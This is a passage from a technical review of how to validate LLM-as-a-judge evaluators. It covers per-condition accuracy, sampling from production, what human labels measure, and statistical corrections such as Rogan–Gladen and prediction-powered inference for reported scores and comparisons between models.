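A single accuracy figure can also hide the kind of mistake that matters most to a team. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a judge's results down into eight conditions. Four are based on the error in the worse answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim, or an omitted qualification such as a medical contraindication. Three test whether the judge stays correct when the style, length or order of the answers changes, and the last assesses the judge's explanation.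 The breakdown covers 139 difficult pairs of answers that the researchers built without reference to the judges' mistakes.

| Judge | Correct on all 139 pairs | Correct on the 30 omission pairs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.3% | 36.7% (23–52) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 38.3% (23–53) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 38.3% (22–53) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1% | 33.3% (18–48) |
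| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.3% | 56.7% (42–72) |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 36.7% (23–52) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 51.7% (38–65) |

Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy did not predict which judges noticed omissions. That seems right, but the table is weak evidence that Llama and GPT-4o-mini are good at noticing them. Guessing would score 50%, which is well inside both judges' intervals, and GPT-4o-mini was close to guessing on the whole set. The other judges mostly preferred the answer with the omission. To make these pairs difficult, a model added a minor flaw to the better answer and some correct statements to the worse one. A judge could therefore do badly by noticing the minor flaw but missing the omission, while a judge that noticed neither would score about 50%.

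The full collection has 523 omission pairs. The ranking of judges on these pairs was nearly the reverse of their ranking on invented facts (rank correlation −0.86). But most judges scored above 90% on most conditions in the collection, so the ranking may reflect only small differences in score. The errors were also inserted deliberately, and no existing benchmark labels omissions in naturally written pairs. A team whose judge checks legal or medical advice would have to collect real omissions from its own system.

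Li and colleagues also found that judges can keep the same ranking while their accuracy falls. JudgeBench-Pro adds misleading features to response pairs like those in JudgeBench. The seven judges had the same ranking on both benchmarks when scored by how often they were right in both answer orders. But Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 66.4% on JudgeBench to 15.6% on JudgeBench-Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 86.8% to 71.4%. A benchmark may therefore show which of two judges is better without showing whether either is accurate enough to use.

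### Sampling from production

Only a sample from production can show how common each kind of response is there and how often the judge is wrong across all traffic. Such a sample can also contain errors that no benchmark author thought to include. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, reports a blinded human audit of its production judge on sampled cases. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes judges calibrated on benchmarks built from one company's requests, and advises anyone with a different deployment, language or mix of requests to calibrate again.

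A sample of responses from one quiet afternoon may not resemble a whole week's. Sampling individual responses also gives long conversations more weight than sampling conversations does, so a team that wants to know how many customers receive a bad answer should sample customers or conversations.

When faults are rare, a team can use the judge's verdicts to find more of them, provided it also samples the responses the judge passed. Suppose a judge grades 20,000 responses in a week, failing 1,000 and passing 19,000. People label 200 randomly chosen responses from each group.

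| Judge's verdict | Responses | Labelled | Bad responses found | Estimated bad responses in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 |
| Pass | 19,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 380 |

In the labelled sample, the judge caught 120 of the 124 bad responses, or 97%. That figure is much too high as an estimate for production, because the team labelled a fifth of the responses the judge failed but only about 1% of those it passed. Scaling each group up to its real size gives 600 caught out of 980 bad responses, a specificity of about 61%.

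Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only four bad responses among those that passed. The 95% interval for their share runs from about 0.6% to 5.0%, so specificity could be anywhere from 39% to 85%, even if the 600 is exact. Labelling 1,000 passed responses and finding 20 bad ones would narrow this range to about 51% to 72%. Labelling more passed responses therefore tends to reduce the uncertainty more than labelling more failed ones, though teams are often tempted to label the failed ones because that is where the faults are.

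A production sample also goes out of date. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that real users' prompts changed over time, and that a model trained on earlier prompts increasingly lost to one trained on current prompts. The study measured the answering models, with GPT-4o as the judge, so it is only indirect evidence about judges, but judges read the prompts too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a representative sample and revalidating whenever the provider updates the judge model. An upgrade to the model being graded is an equally good reason to revalidate.

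Sets of hard cases are still useful for comparing judges and for testing changes to a prompt. A fault that occurs in 1% of responses would appear only about five times in a random sample of 500, which is too few to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. A collection of 100 such faults, each paired with a similar response that doesn't have the fault, could easily distinguish them. The team can add each new mistake it finds in production to this collection, but it should leave the collection out of its accuracy estimate, which would otherwise fall every time the team added a hard case.

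## What the human labels measure

A team can use a labelled sample from production to measure its judge's accuracy only if the labels record what the team needs to know, and even careful annotators can produce labels that don't.

Annotators may see different material from the judge. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that it has issued a refund. An annotator who can open the payment records finds no refund and fails the reply, but the judge sees only the conversation and passes it.

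Human labels may measure something other than what the team wants to know. For example, a team may want to know whether replies are accurate but ask annotators which of two replies they would rather receive, and some will choose the friendlier one. A judge that also favors friendly replies will agree with those annotators, whether or not it can assess accuracy.

A labelling question may have more than one defensible answer. For example, a reply might offer to replace a broken kettle but not apologise. Two annotators call it helpful and one does not, though all three would accept either answer. The form allows each annotator only one answer, so the study records "helpful" as the truth and counts an LLM judge that answers "not helpful" as wrong.

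### One judge, two panels

In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5 32B, with both panels. The table gives the correlations.

| Quality rated | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
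| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge looks moderately good when compared with the experts' labels but useless when compared with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, so they were not answering at random. However, their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The system explained about 1% of the variation in their ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. Perhaps the crowdworkers were partly rating the articles.

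Checking agreement between annotators would not have revealed the problem, because both panels' average ratings were reliable. A better check for a team that wants to compare systems is whether its labels differ between systems at all.

Both panels had the same written instructions, but the experts rated twice and could see each other's first scores during the second round. Narayanan could not determine whether expertise, procedure or something else caused the difference. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges.

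User votes can vary in a similar way. On *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare answers from models that search the web, voters favoured answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as ones that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), so a judge could match these votes well and still be poor at checking sources. Users of *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations.

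### Whether verdicts change when they should

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* proposes a test on edited responses that gives each judge two scores. S is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R is the share of meaningful edits that change it. Both scores are needed because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S and an R of zero.

The researchers tested one property: whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. If a study suggests that a drug may reduce pain in adults, deleting "may" makes the claim too strong, and replacing "adults" with "patients of all ages" makes it too broad. Changing the format or the order of the clauses should make no difference. Three annotators compared each original with its edited version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either went further than its evidence. Their decisions left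 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones.

Seven judges averaged 0.945 for S and 0.319 for R, so they missed about two thirds of the meaningful changes. S is high partly because the researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above. The main finding is the low R, which ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All seven judges detected broader claims more often than stronger ones.

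Most of these judges are small or cheap models, and the result is little evidence of whether a judge would notice, for example, a wrong refund. The test of S also leaves out length, one of the best-known influences on judges. The researchers had planned to include two kinds of edit that lengthen a sentence, but dropped them because annotators could not agree that they were harmless. One annotator in three thought that describing something more precisely changed the claim. The remaining edits changed only format, register and word order.

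The paper also examines why ordinary validation might miss such a weakness. The researchers trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. These reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, 62.4% of RewardBench's labels and 54.7% of those in RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. RewardBench's designers tried to keep judges from scoring higher by preferring long answers, but always picking the shorter answer matches the label on 59.7% of its pairs.

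GPT-4's 85% agreement with MT-Bench voters is therefore less impressive than it looks against a 50% baseline. The comparison between GPT-4 and the predictors is rough, because the predictors had learned from other votes in the same collection, and short sequences of characters carry some meaning as well as style. The researchers had expected human votes to be harder to predict from such features than RewardBench's labels, which come from each answer's assigned role in its pair. They conclude that either their theory is incomplete or people's preferences on these questions depend largely on length. In the second case, the votes accurately reflect preference but are weak evidence of correctness. A team can check its own labels in a similar way by measuring how well length alone predicts them.

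### A judge that counted reports as errors

A judge that answers the wrong question can also bias a comparison between systems. In June 2026, the first version of a study by Carson Rodrigues reported that AI agents picked up each other's errors when they could read each other's messages. The new version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), withdraws that conclusion. The agents' outputs from the original runs were not saved, so the new version re-scores a later, unpublished set of runs that had shown the same pattern.

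In these runs, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor arranged a trip, but the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The agents either exchanged no messages or received everything their teammates wrote. The original judge compared each output with six facts and flagged any statement that contradicted them. If the planner pointed out that the booking agent had the wrong city, the judge counted the error against the planner.

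Three new judges separated wrong values that an agent asserted from wrong values it attributed to another source. The table gives the average share of the six facts in each category.

| Measure | No messages | All messages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the original judge | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |
| Wrong value mentioned in any way | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
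| Wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |

An agent can report a teammate's error only if it learns of it, so sharing messages greatly increased how often agents reported other sources' errors. Counting these reports as errors added about 37 points to the condition with shared messages and about 15 to the one without, so the mistake did not cancel out of the comparison. Running more trials would have given a more precise estimate of this false difference but would not have reduced it.

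The bias was almost as large as it could be for the facts most affected. The wrong destination also implied a wrong airport, so it affected two of the six facts, and the planner and advisor wrote five of every eight graded outputs. Their reports could therefore add at most 2/6 × 5/8, or 20.8 points, and they added 20.4. But of the 50 outputs these two agents wrote when messages were shared, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the right destination.

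Comparing the original judge with human labels might not have exposed the mistake. Each new judge's agreement with the original had a kappa between 0.65 and 0.72 when the new judges counted every mention of a wrong value, but between 0.36 and 0.41 when they counted only assertions. Annotators would probably have agreed with the original judge if asked whether the text contradicted the facts, but probably not if asked whether the agent had made a false claim.

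Rodrigues has no human labels yet, and the table's figures for shared messages come from only ten trials. The small effect on assertions is also uncertain. In 40 new trials per condition, assertions fell by 5.1 points when two Claude judges both had to find one, but rose by 1.6 points when one judge was enough. Mentions rose under both rules. When Claude Opus 5.5 played the agents, with 16 trials per condition, asserted errors fell from 15.6% to 1.8% while mentions rose by 22.8 points. A team that used the original score to choose between agent designs would have favoured agents that didn't mention each other's mistakes.

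### When several ratings are defensible

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies questions for which an annotator might consider more than one rating reasonable. Annotators usually have to pick one rating, a design called forced choice. The paper's alternative is to collect a response set, which is every rating the annotator finds reasonable.

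Forcing annotators to choose one label loses information that can change a decision. Suppose 30% of annotators label a remark toxic and 70% label it not toxic. If nobody in the second group would also accept "toxic", then 30% of annotators consider that label reasonable. If 40% of the second group would accept it, the total is 58%. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, but a filter that removes remarks at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should keep the remark in the first case and remove it in the second.

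This loss can also lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a test includes 40 borderline remarks for which annotators would accept either label but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. Judge A also accepts either label but chooses "toxic" when forced to pick. Judge B accepts only "not toxic". Under forced choice, B agrees with the annotators on all 40 remarks and A agrees on none. Yet A is the better judge for the filter on these remarks, because it accepts both labels, as the annotators do.

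Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using standard agreement measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that the existing datasets had no human response sets, so the researchers simulated them by varying how often an annotator who chose one label would also accept the other. The 31% gap arose under some of these assumptions and does not estimate how much a typical team would lose. On one task, both approaches selected the same judge.

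The researchers did ask each judge for both kinds of rating. For fluency in SummEval, a judge that gave a negative rating would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model. Judges that differ this much cannot all resolve borderline cases the way people do.

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators and judges what to do with borderline cases, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. Otherwise, a team can collect response sets and compare how often people and the judge accept each option. This may take annotators longer, but it isn't necessary for every item. In the simulations, having both forced choices and response sets for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for all of them. If a team has only forced choices, comparing the full spread of votes usually works better than comparing majority verdicts.

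### What annotators should see

Many researchers show annotators exactly what the judge sees. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the annotator received the same facts, request and claim as the judge, which the paper calls "a matched input". *The Culture Within* (2026) did the same when validating two judges that assessed whether responses followed a documented cultural norm. Human labels matched the judges' verdicts about 86% of the time, and the judges were stricter in most disagreements. Matching the inputs makes this result easier to interpret, since the strictness cannot be due to missing information. It also seems unfair to call a judge inaccurate when the correct verdict depended on information it never received, such as a payment record.

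Annotators should not see the judge's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which those who received a model's suggested labels moved strongly towards them. Evaluating models against these annotations raised F1 scores by as much as 0.56 for some labels.

Matched inputs hide any error that neither the judge nor the annotators can detect. Suppose 100 replies say that a refund is on its way, but the shop never issued 20 of the refunds. If the judge and the annotators see only the replies, they may well pass all 100. Agreement is then 100%, but the judge's specificity against the payment records is zero, because it passed all 20 false replies. Only annotators with more information can reveal this. Similarly, the graders in *No Free Labels* had the experts' answers and could expose mistakes that judges without references missed.

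A team can get both kinds of evidence by labelling a sample twice. Annotators first grade each reply using only the judge's inputs. Once those grades are fixed, they receive the payment records and grade the replies again. Suppose the second round identifies 50 bad replies. In the first round, the annotators had failed 30 of them, and the judge had failed 24 of those 30 and none of the other 20. The judge probably needs more evidence in its prompt to catch the 20 that the annotators first missed. Better instructions or a stronger model might catch the six that only the judge missed. This division is approximate because a strong judge may know things that annotators do not, as GPT-6 Astra did when its answers were right and the physicists' solutions were wrong.

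A claim about whether production replies are correct should rest on the second set of labels. The first set is better for validating a judge of politeness, because an annotator who has just learned that the refund never arrived may find the same cheerful reply rude.

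## From judge error rates to reported scores and comparisons

Sensitivity and specificity describe individual verdicts, but most people who rely on a judge see only aggregate figures, such as a pass rate of 75% or a four-point gain over last month's model. The same error rates can make one of these figures badly wrong while leaving another accurate.

### The pass rate a judge reports

Let θ be the share of a system's responses that are truly correct. The judge passes the correct responses it recognises and the incorrect ones it misses, so its pass rate p is

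p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives p = (1 − specificity) + J·θ, where J is Youden's J. A system with no correct responses scores 1 − specificity, and each point of true accuracy adds only J points to the score. The invented judge in the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.975 and a specificity of 0.40, would give a system with no correct responses 60% and a perfect one 97.5%.

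Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high when θ is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity) and too low when θ is above it. For the invented judge, this threshold is 96%, so its scores are too high for almost every system.

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

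θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

The invented judge passed 90 of its 100 responses, and (0.90 + 0.40 − 1)/0.375 gives 0.80, the true share.

Dividing by J also magnifies any uncertainty in the error rates. The invented study had only 20 bad responses and 80 good ones, so even with an unlimited number of judged responses, the corrected score would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Averaging the 100 human labels alone would give a margin of about 8 points. For a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, the analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that J must be above about 0.71 before the correction can beat averaging the same number of human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval. The correction is attractive because a team can reuse old labels for a new system, but that reuse is also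 where the correction goes wrong.

### Correcting with the wrong error rates

Suppose validation finds a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, so J is 0.80. The production model writes more convincing wrong answers, and on these the judge's specificity is only 0.60. If 70% of the production responses are correct, the judge reports

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75

and the correction with the validation rates gives

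(0.75 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.81

The raw score was 5 points too high and the corrected score 11. If the judge's error rates had matched those measured in validation, the raw score would have been 0.66, and the correction would rightly have raised it to 0.70. In production, the raw score was already too high, and the correction raised it further.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that remains after such a correction. Writing Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is

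[θ(Se in production − Se in study) + (1 − θ)(Sp in study − Sp in production)] / J in study

In the example, this error is 0.30 × 0.30 / 0.80, or 11 points. If 95% of the production responses were correct, the same loss of specificity would cause an error of only 2 points, because it affects only incorrect responses and there would be few of them.

The corrected value is above 100%, which is impossible, whenever the raw pass rate is higher than the sensitivity. This means that the sample was small or that the error rates don't apply. Li and colleagues got values above 100% for 30 of the 35 scores they corrected, and they did not use those values as estimates. The likely cause in their case is that they applied the formula to judges' accuracies instead of pass rates. If a judge is equally accurate whichever position the better answer is in, the formula then gives 100%, whatever the judge's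 overall accuracy.

### Labels from the system being measured

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids borrowed error rates. People label a random sample of the responses from the system being measured, and the team subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from its score on everything else:

estimate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled responses − (judge's pass rate − human pass rate, both on the labelled sample)

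Suppose the judge passes 75% of 10,000 production responses. In a random sample of 400 others, it passes 304 (76%) and people pass 284 (71%). The judge's rate is 5 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 5 points from 75% gives an estimate of 70% for the rate at which people would pass the 10,000 responses. The team does not need to know whether the excess comes from poor specificity or something else. The method also works for numerical scores.

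A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate and adds the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets, multiplied by a weight. A weight of one gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of zero ignores the judge. The best weight shrinks towards zero as J does, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

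The table shows the margins for a system with 70% correct responses, given 400 random labels and an unlimited number of judged responses. The margins follow from the variance formulas in the two papers.

| Method | 95% margin, sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.90 | 95% margin, sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.5 points | ±4.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.7 points | ±7.2 points |
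| PPI | ±3.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.8 points | ±3.8 points |

With PPI++, using the better judge improves precision as much as having about two and a half times as many human labels, and using the weaker one improves it as much as having about 40% more. For the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

PPI depends on how the team chooses the responses to label. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) lists non-random labelling as a known cause of failure. A team that labelled only the replies customers had complained about would measure the judge's error on those replies and subtract it from a score for all replies. Unequal sampling is fine if the team knows each response's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. Ameur and colleagues also warn against checking the results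 repeatedly and stopping once they look decisive. In 200 simulated audits with a check after every response, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5% of audits, but they were wider.

### When old labels still work

Lee and colleagues compare what each correction requires when the population changes. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the judge's error rates are the same in both settings (the paper's matching condition), as they are when verdicts depend only on whether the response is correct. PPI with old labels requires more than equal error rates, because the judge's average error also depends on the share of correct responses.

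The table compares two changes, starting from a study with 50% correct responses and a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. It ignores sampling error.

| Situation in production | True score | Raw score | Rogan–Gladen, study labels | PPI, study labels | Either method, production labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% correct, same error rates | 70% | 66% | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| 70% correct, specificity 0.60 | 70% | 75% | 81% | 75% | 70% |

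Landesberg and Narayan confirmed the advantage in the table's first row using human preference votes. They varied the share of positive labels in the calibration sample from 30% to 70%, while the test set stayed at about 51%. The Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average, while their own method, which converts continuous judge scores, was off by up to 14 points. When the shares matched, their method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen.

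The team can estimate separate error rates for each kind of response if the rates depend on something it can observe, such as length, but this takes a lot of labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated agent runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the target runs fell in groups with at least five good and five bad labelled examples. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the estimates were still off by 7.7 points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the target runs instead kept the average error at about 2 points.

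### Sharing error rates between two models

If a judge has the same error rates on models A and B, the constant term in the pass rate cancels from the comparison:

p(A) − p(B) = J · (θ(A) − θ(B))

The reported difference has the right sign but is too small, and dividing it by J corrects its size. A team that has already labelled its current model's answers may therefore want to reuse the judge's error rates from those answers for every model it compares with the current one.

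*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judges' error rates and the rest to compare the models. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma the challenger.

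In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points better. The table gives estimates of that difference, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| J on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Raw difference | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
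| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction gave the wrong sign for both judges, with intervals that excluded zero. Most of the error came from a difference in sensitivity, as Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The mismatch in error rates, weighted by the shares of Gemma's answers that were right and wrong, is about 17 points. The correction divides this by Qwen's J of 0.38, which increases it to 46 points. Gemma's corrected accuracy was 24%, while its true accuracy was 77%.

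PPI++ recovered the right sign but made Gemma's lead about three times too large. Both estimates use the same split of the questions, so an unlucky split may explain part of the error. Fiedler shows that if the models share labels, the PPI++ weight must equal 1/J, so PPI++ still divides by J and is equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

A team could test whether J differs between models before sharing error rates, but the test can miss a small mismatch that still produces a false winner when the models are nearly tied. In mathematics, where the true difference between the two models was only +0.3, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, and again the intervals excluded zero.

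Raw scores can also give the right comparison by accident. On law questions, the difference between the models in Mistral Large's raw scores was +2.5 points, almost exactly the true +2.6, although those scores overstated each model's accuracy by about 39 points.

Comparing more systems creates more pairs that can be ranked wrongly. Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose runs differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Correcting all four agents' scores with the same pair of error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points and never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts. The simulation doesn't estimate how often this happens. They also cite an analysis of real web agents in which three judges had sensitivities of 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. Longer runs may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause. When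 error rates calibrated on all but one agent were used to correct the remaining agent's score, the result ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low.

### Comparing two prompts

A study may compare the same models under two conditions, such as a neutral prompt and one that applies pressure. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the error in the reported difference. If b is the judge's pass rate minus the true rate in one condition, the formula for p gives

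b = (1 − θ)(1 − specificity) − θ(1 − sensitivity)

The reported difference between conditions 1 and 2 is therefore wrong by b₁ − b₂. A judge with high overall accuracy can still have a large b₁ − b₂ if it makes most of its mistakes in one condition.

Crayton's case concerns six models answering 180 questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. The scorer looks for unsupported claims about them, and these count as the positive class. It combines fixed rules with an LLM judge for ambiguous responses. In an audit of 288 responses across six prompt conditions, a separate rater and the scorer both found an unsupported claim in 120. The scorer flagged 18 that the rater cleared and missed 4 that the rater flagged. The F1 score over all six conditions is therefore high:

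F1 = 2 × 120 / (2 × 120 + 18 + 4) = 0.916

The scorer wrongly flagged between 2.6% (1 of 38) and 33.3% (7 of 21) of acceptable responses, depending on the condition. With such small groups the variation could be chance, and a test did not reject equal rates (p = 0.105). Better evidence comes from a second audit of 300 combinations of model and question, each with responses under several prompts. The table gives percentage-point differences in the rate of unsupported claims.

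| Comparison | Scorer | Primary rater (95% interval) | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt expressing certainty, against neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Prompt that also asserts existence and asks for no hedging, against neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| The same assertive prompt, against one telling the model to assume existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

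An apparent effect of 9.3 points fell to 2.3, which is compatible with no effect. The other two comparisons kept their direction. The study shows that the effect depends on which rater labels the data, but it doesn't show what people would have found, because both raters were language models (Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3). The raters agreed on 95% of labels, but they could have made the same mistakes. Changing seven of the primary rater's 600 labels could have reduced the 2.3-point effect to zero.

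Crayton applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the second comparison, using separate error rates for each condition. The corrected difference was +3.2 points, with a wide interval (−14.6 to +19.7) because each condition had only 48 labelled responses. Labelling the responses being compared was far more informative than correcting the judge's scores with error rates from a small audit.

The paper proposes a protocol for each comparison a study plans to report:

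1. Before looking at the effects, define the outcome, the two prompts, the models and questions, and how much scoring error the conclusion can tolerate.
2. Draw a sample that represents both conditions, and keep it apart from any collection of hard cases.
3. Hide the hypotheses and the scorer's labels from the raters, and have two raters label part of the sample independently.
4. Report the scorer's errors separately for each condition.
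5. Calculate the difference with both sets of labels on the same cases, along with an interval for the gap between the two results.
6. Keep, weaken or withdraw the claim according to the result, and set it aside if the two prompts don't test the same thing or the audit doesn't apply to the cases in question.
7. Repeat the validation when the prompts, models, scorer or raters change.

This would probably have caught the problem in Rodrigues's study of agents that share messages, where the judge counted reports of a teammate's error as errors.

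### Testing whether a calibration transfers

Labelling every comparison in full is expensive, so a team may prefer to check its old calibration on a small sample, as in Landesberg and Narayan's Causal Judge Evaluation. Once the team has fitted a conversion from judge scores to trusted labels on one system, then for any other system

true average = average converted score + average of (trusted label − converted score)

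The conversion gives the right average for the new system if and only if the last term, the average residual, is zero. The team tests whether it is zero by labeling 50 to 200 of the new system's responses.

The method does not report an absolute score for the deliberately unhelpful system, whose average residual was −0.31. Landesberg and Narayan could have subtracted 0.31 from the estimate, but they prefer to recalibrate on the system's own responses because subtraction corrects only the average. They kept the system's place in the ranking because its score was still the lowest after allowing for the error. This was safe only because the gap was so large, since an error of 0.31 would easily have reversed the order of two systems of similar quality.

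A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If the residuals for single responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error for their average with 50 labels is about 5.5 points, so a system could pass with an error large enough to change a release decision. Reporting the interval for the average residual would be more informative than reporting a pass.

A team can report a range instead of refusing to give a score. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the labelled data cover 80% of an agent's runs, and the successes among those amount to 44.5% of all runs. The judge's accuracy on the remaining 20% is unknown, so the true success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. Extrapolating from the short runs would have given 43.1%, which is below the range.

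### Which errors each use can tolerate

Whether an error matters depends on what the team does with the score. The table assumes that J is positive and ignores sampling error.

| Use | Same error rates for every system | Error rates that differ between systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Order is correct | Reverses a pair if the difference in bias outweighs the true gap |
| Absolute score | Wrong unless corrected | Still wrong after correction with shared rates |
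| Difference | Shrinks to J times its true size | Can grow, vanish or change sign |
| Pass threshold | Decisions are right if the team adjusts the threshold | Wrong decisions near the threshold |

Judge errors do the least harm when scores are used only to rank systems. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, raw judge scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, although the 95% intervals around those scores never contained the true values. Four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful system, which was easy to place last, so a ranking of close competitors would have been less accurate.

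A pass threshold can work with a biased judge if the bias is stable. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, a system that is truly 80% correct gets a raw score of 74%, so a rule that releases systems at least 80% correct needs a raw-score cut-off of 74%. A cut-off left at 80% would hold back every system that is truly less than 87.5% correct. If specificity then falls to 0.60, the system in the earlier example, which is truly 70% correct, gets a raw score of 75% and passes the adjusted rule. Systems far from the threshold get the right decision either way, so labels are most useful for those close to it.

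Teams often decide whether to ship a change based on the difference in scores between the old and new versions. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that if the judge's errors differ between the two versions, adding test questions makes the estimated difference more precise but no less biased. Even an unbiased difference in judged quality may not predict what users do. A support agent's replies could become more accurate without any fall in the number of customers who write again. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes using past launches to estimate how well changes in test scores predict changes in user outcomes. The team would ship or reject a new version on its test score alone only when the risk of being wrong was low, and would otherwise run an A/B test. When Schultzberg applied an illustrative version of this rule to 183 interventions from the Upworthy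 Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments, all of them required an A/B test.
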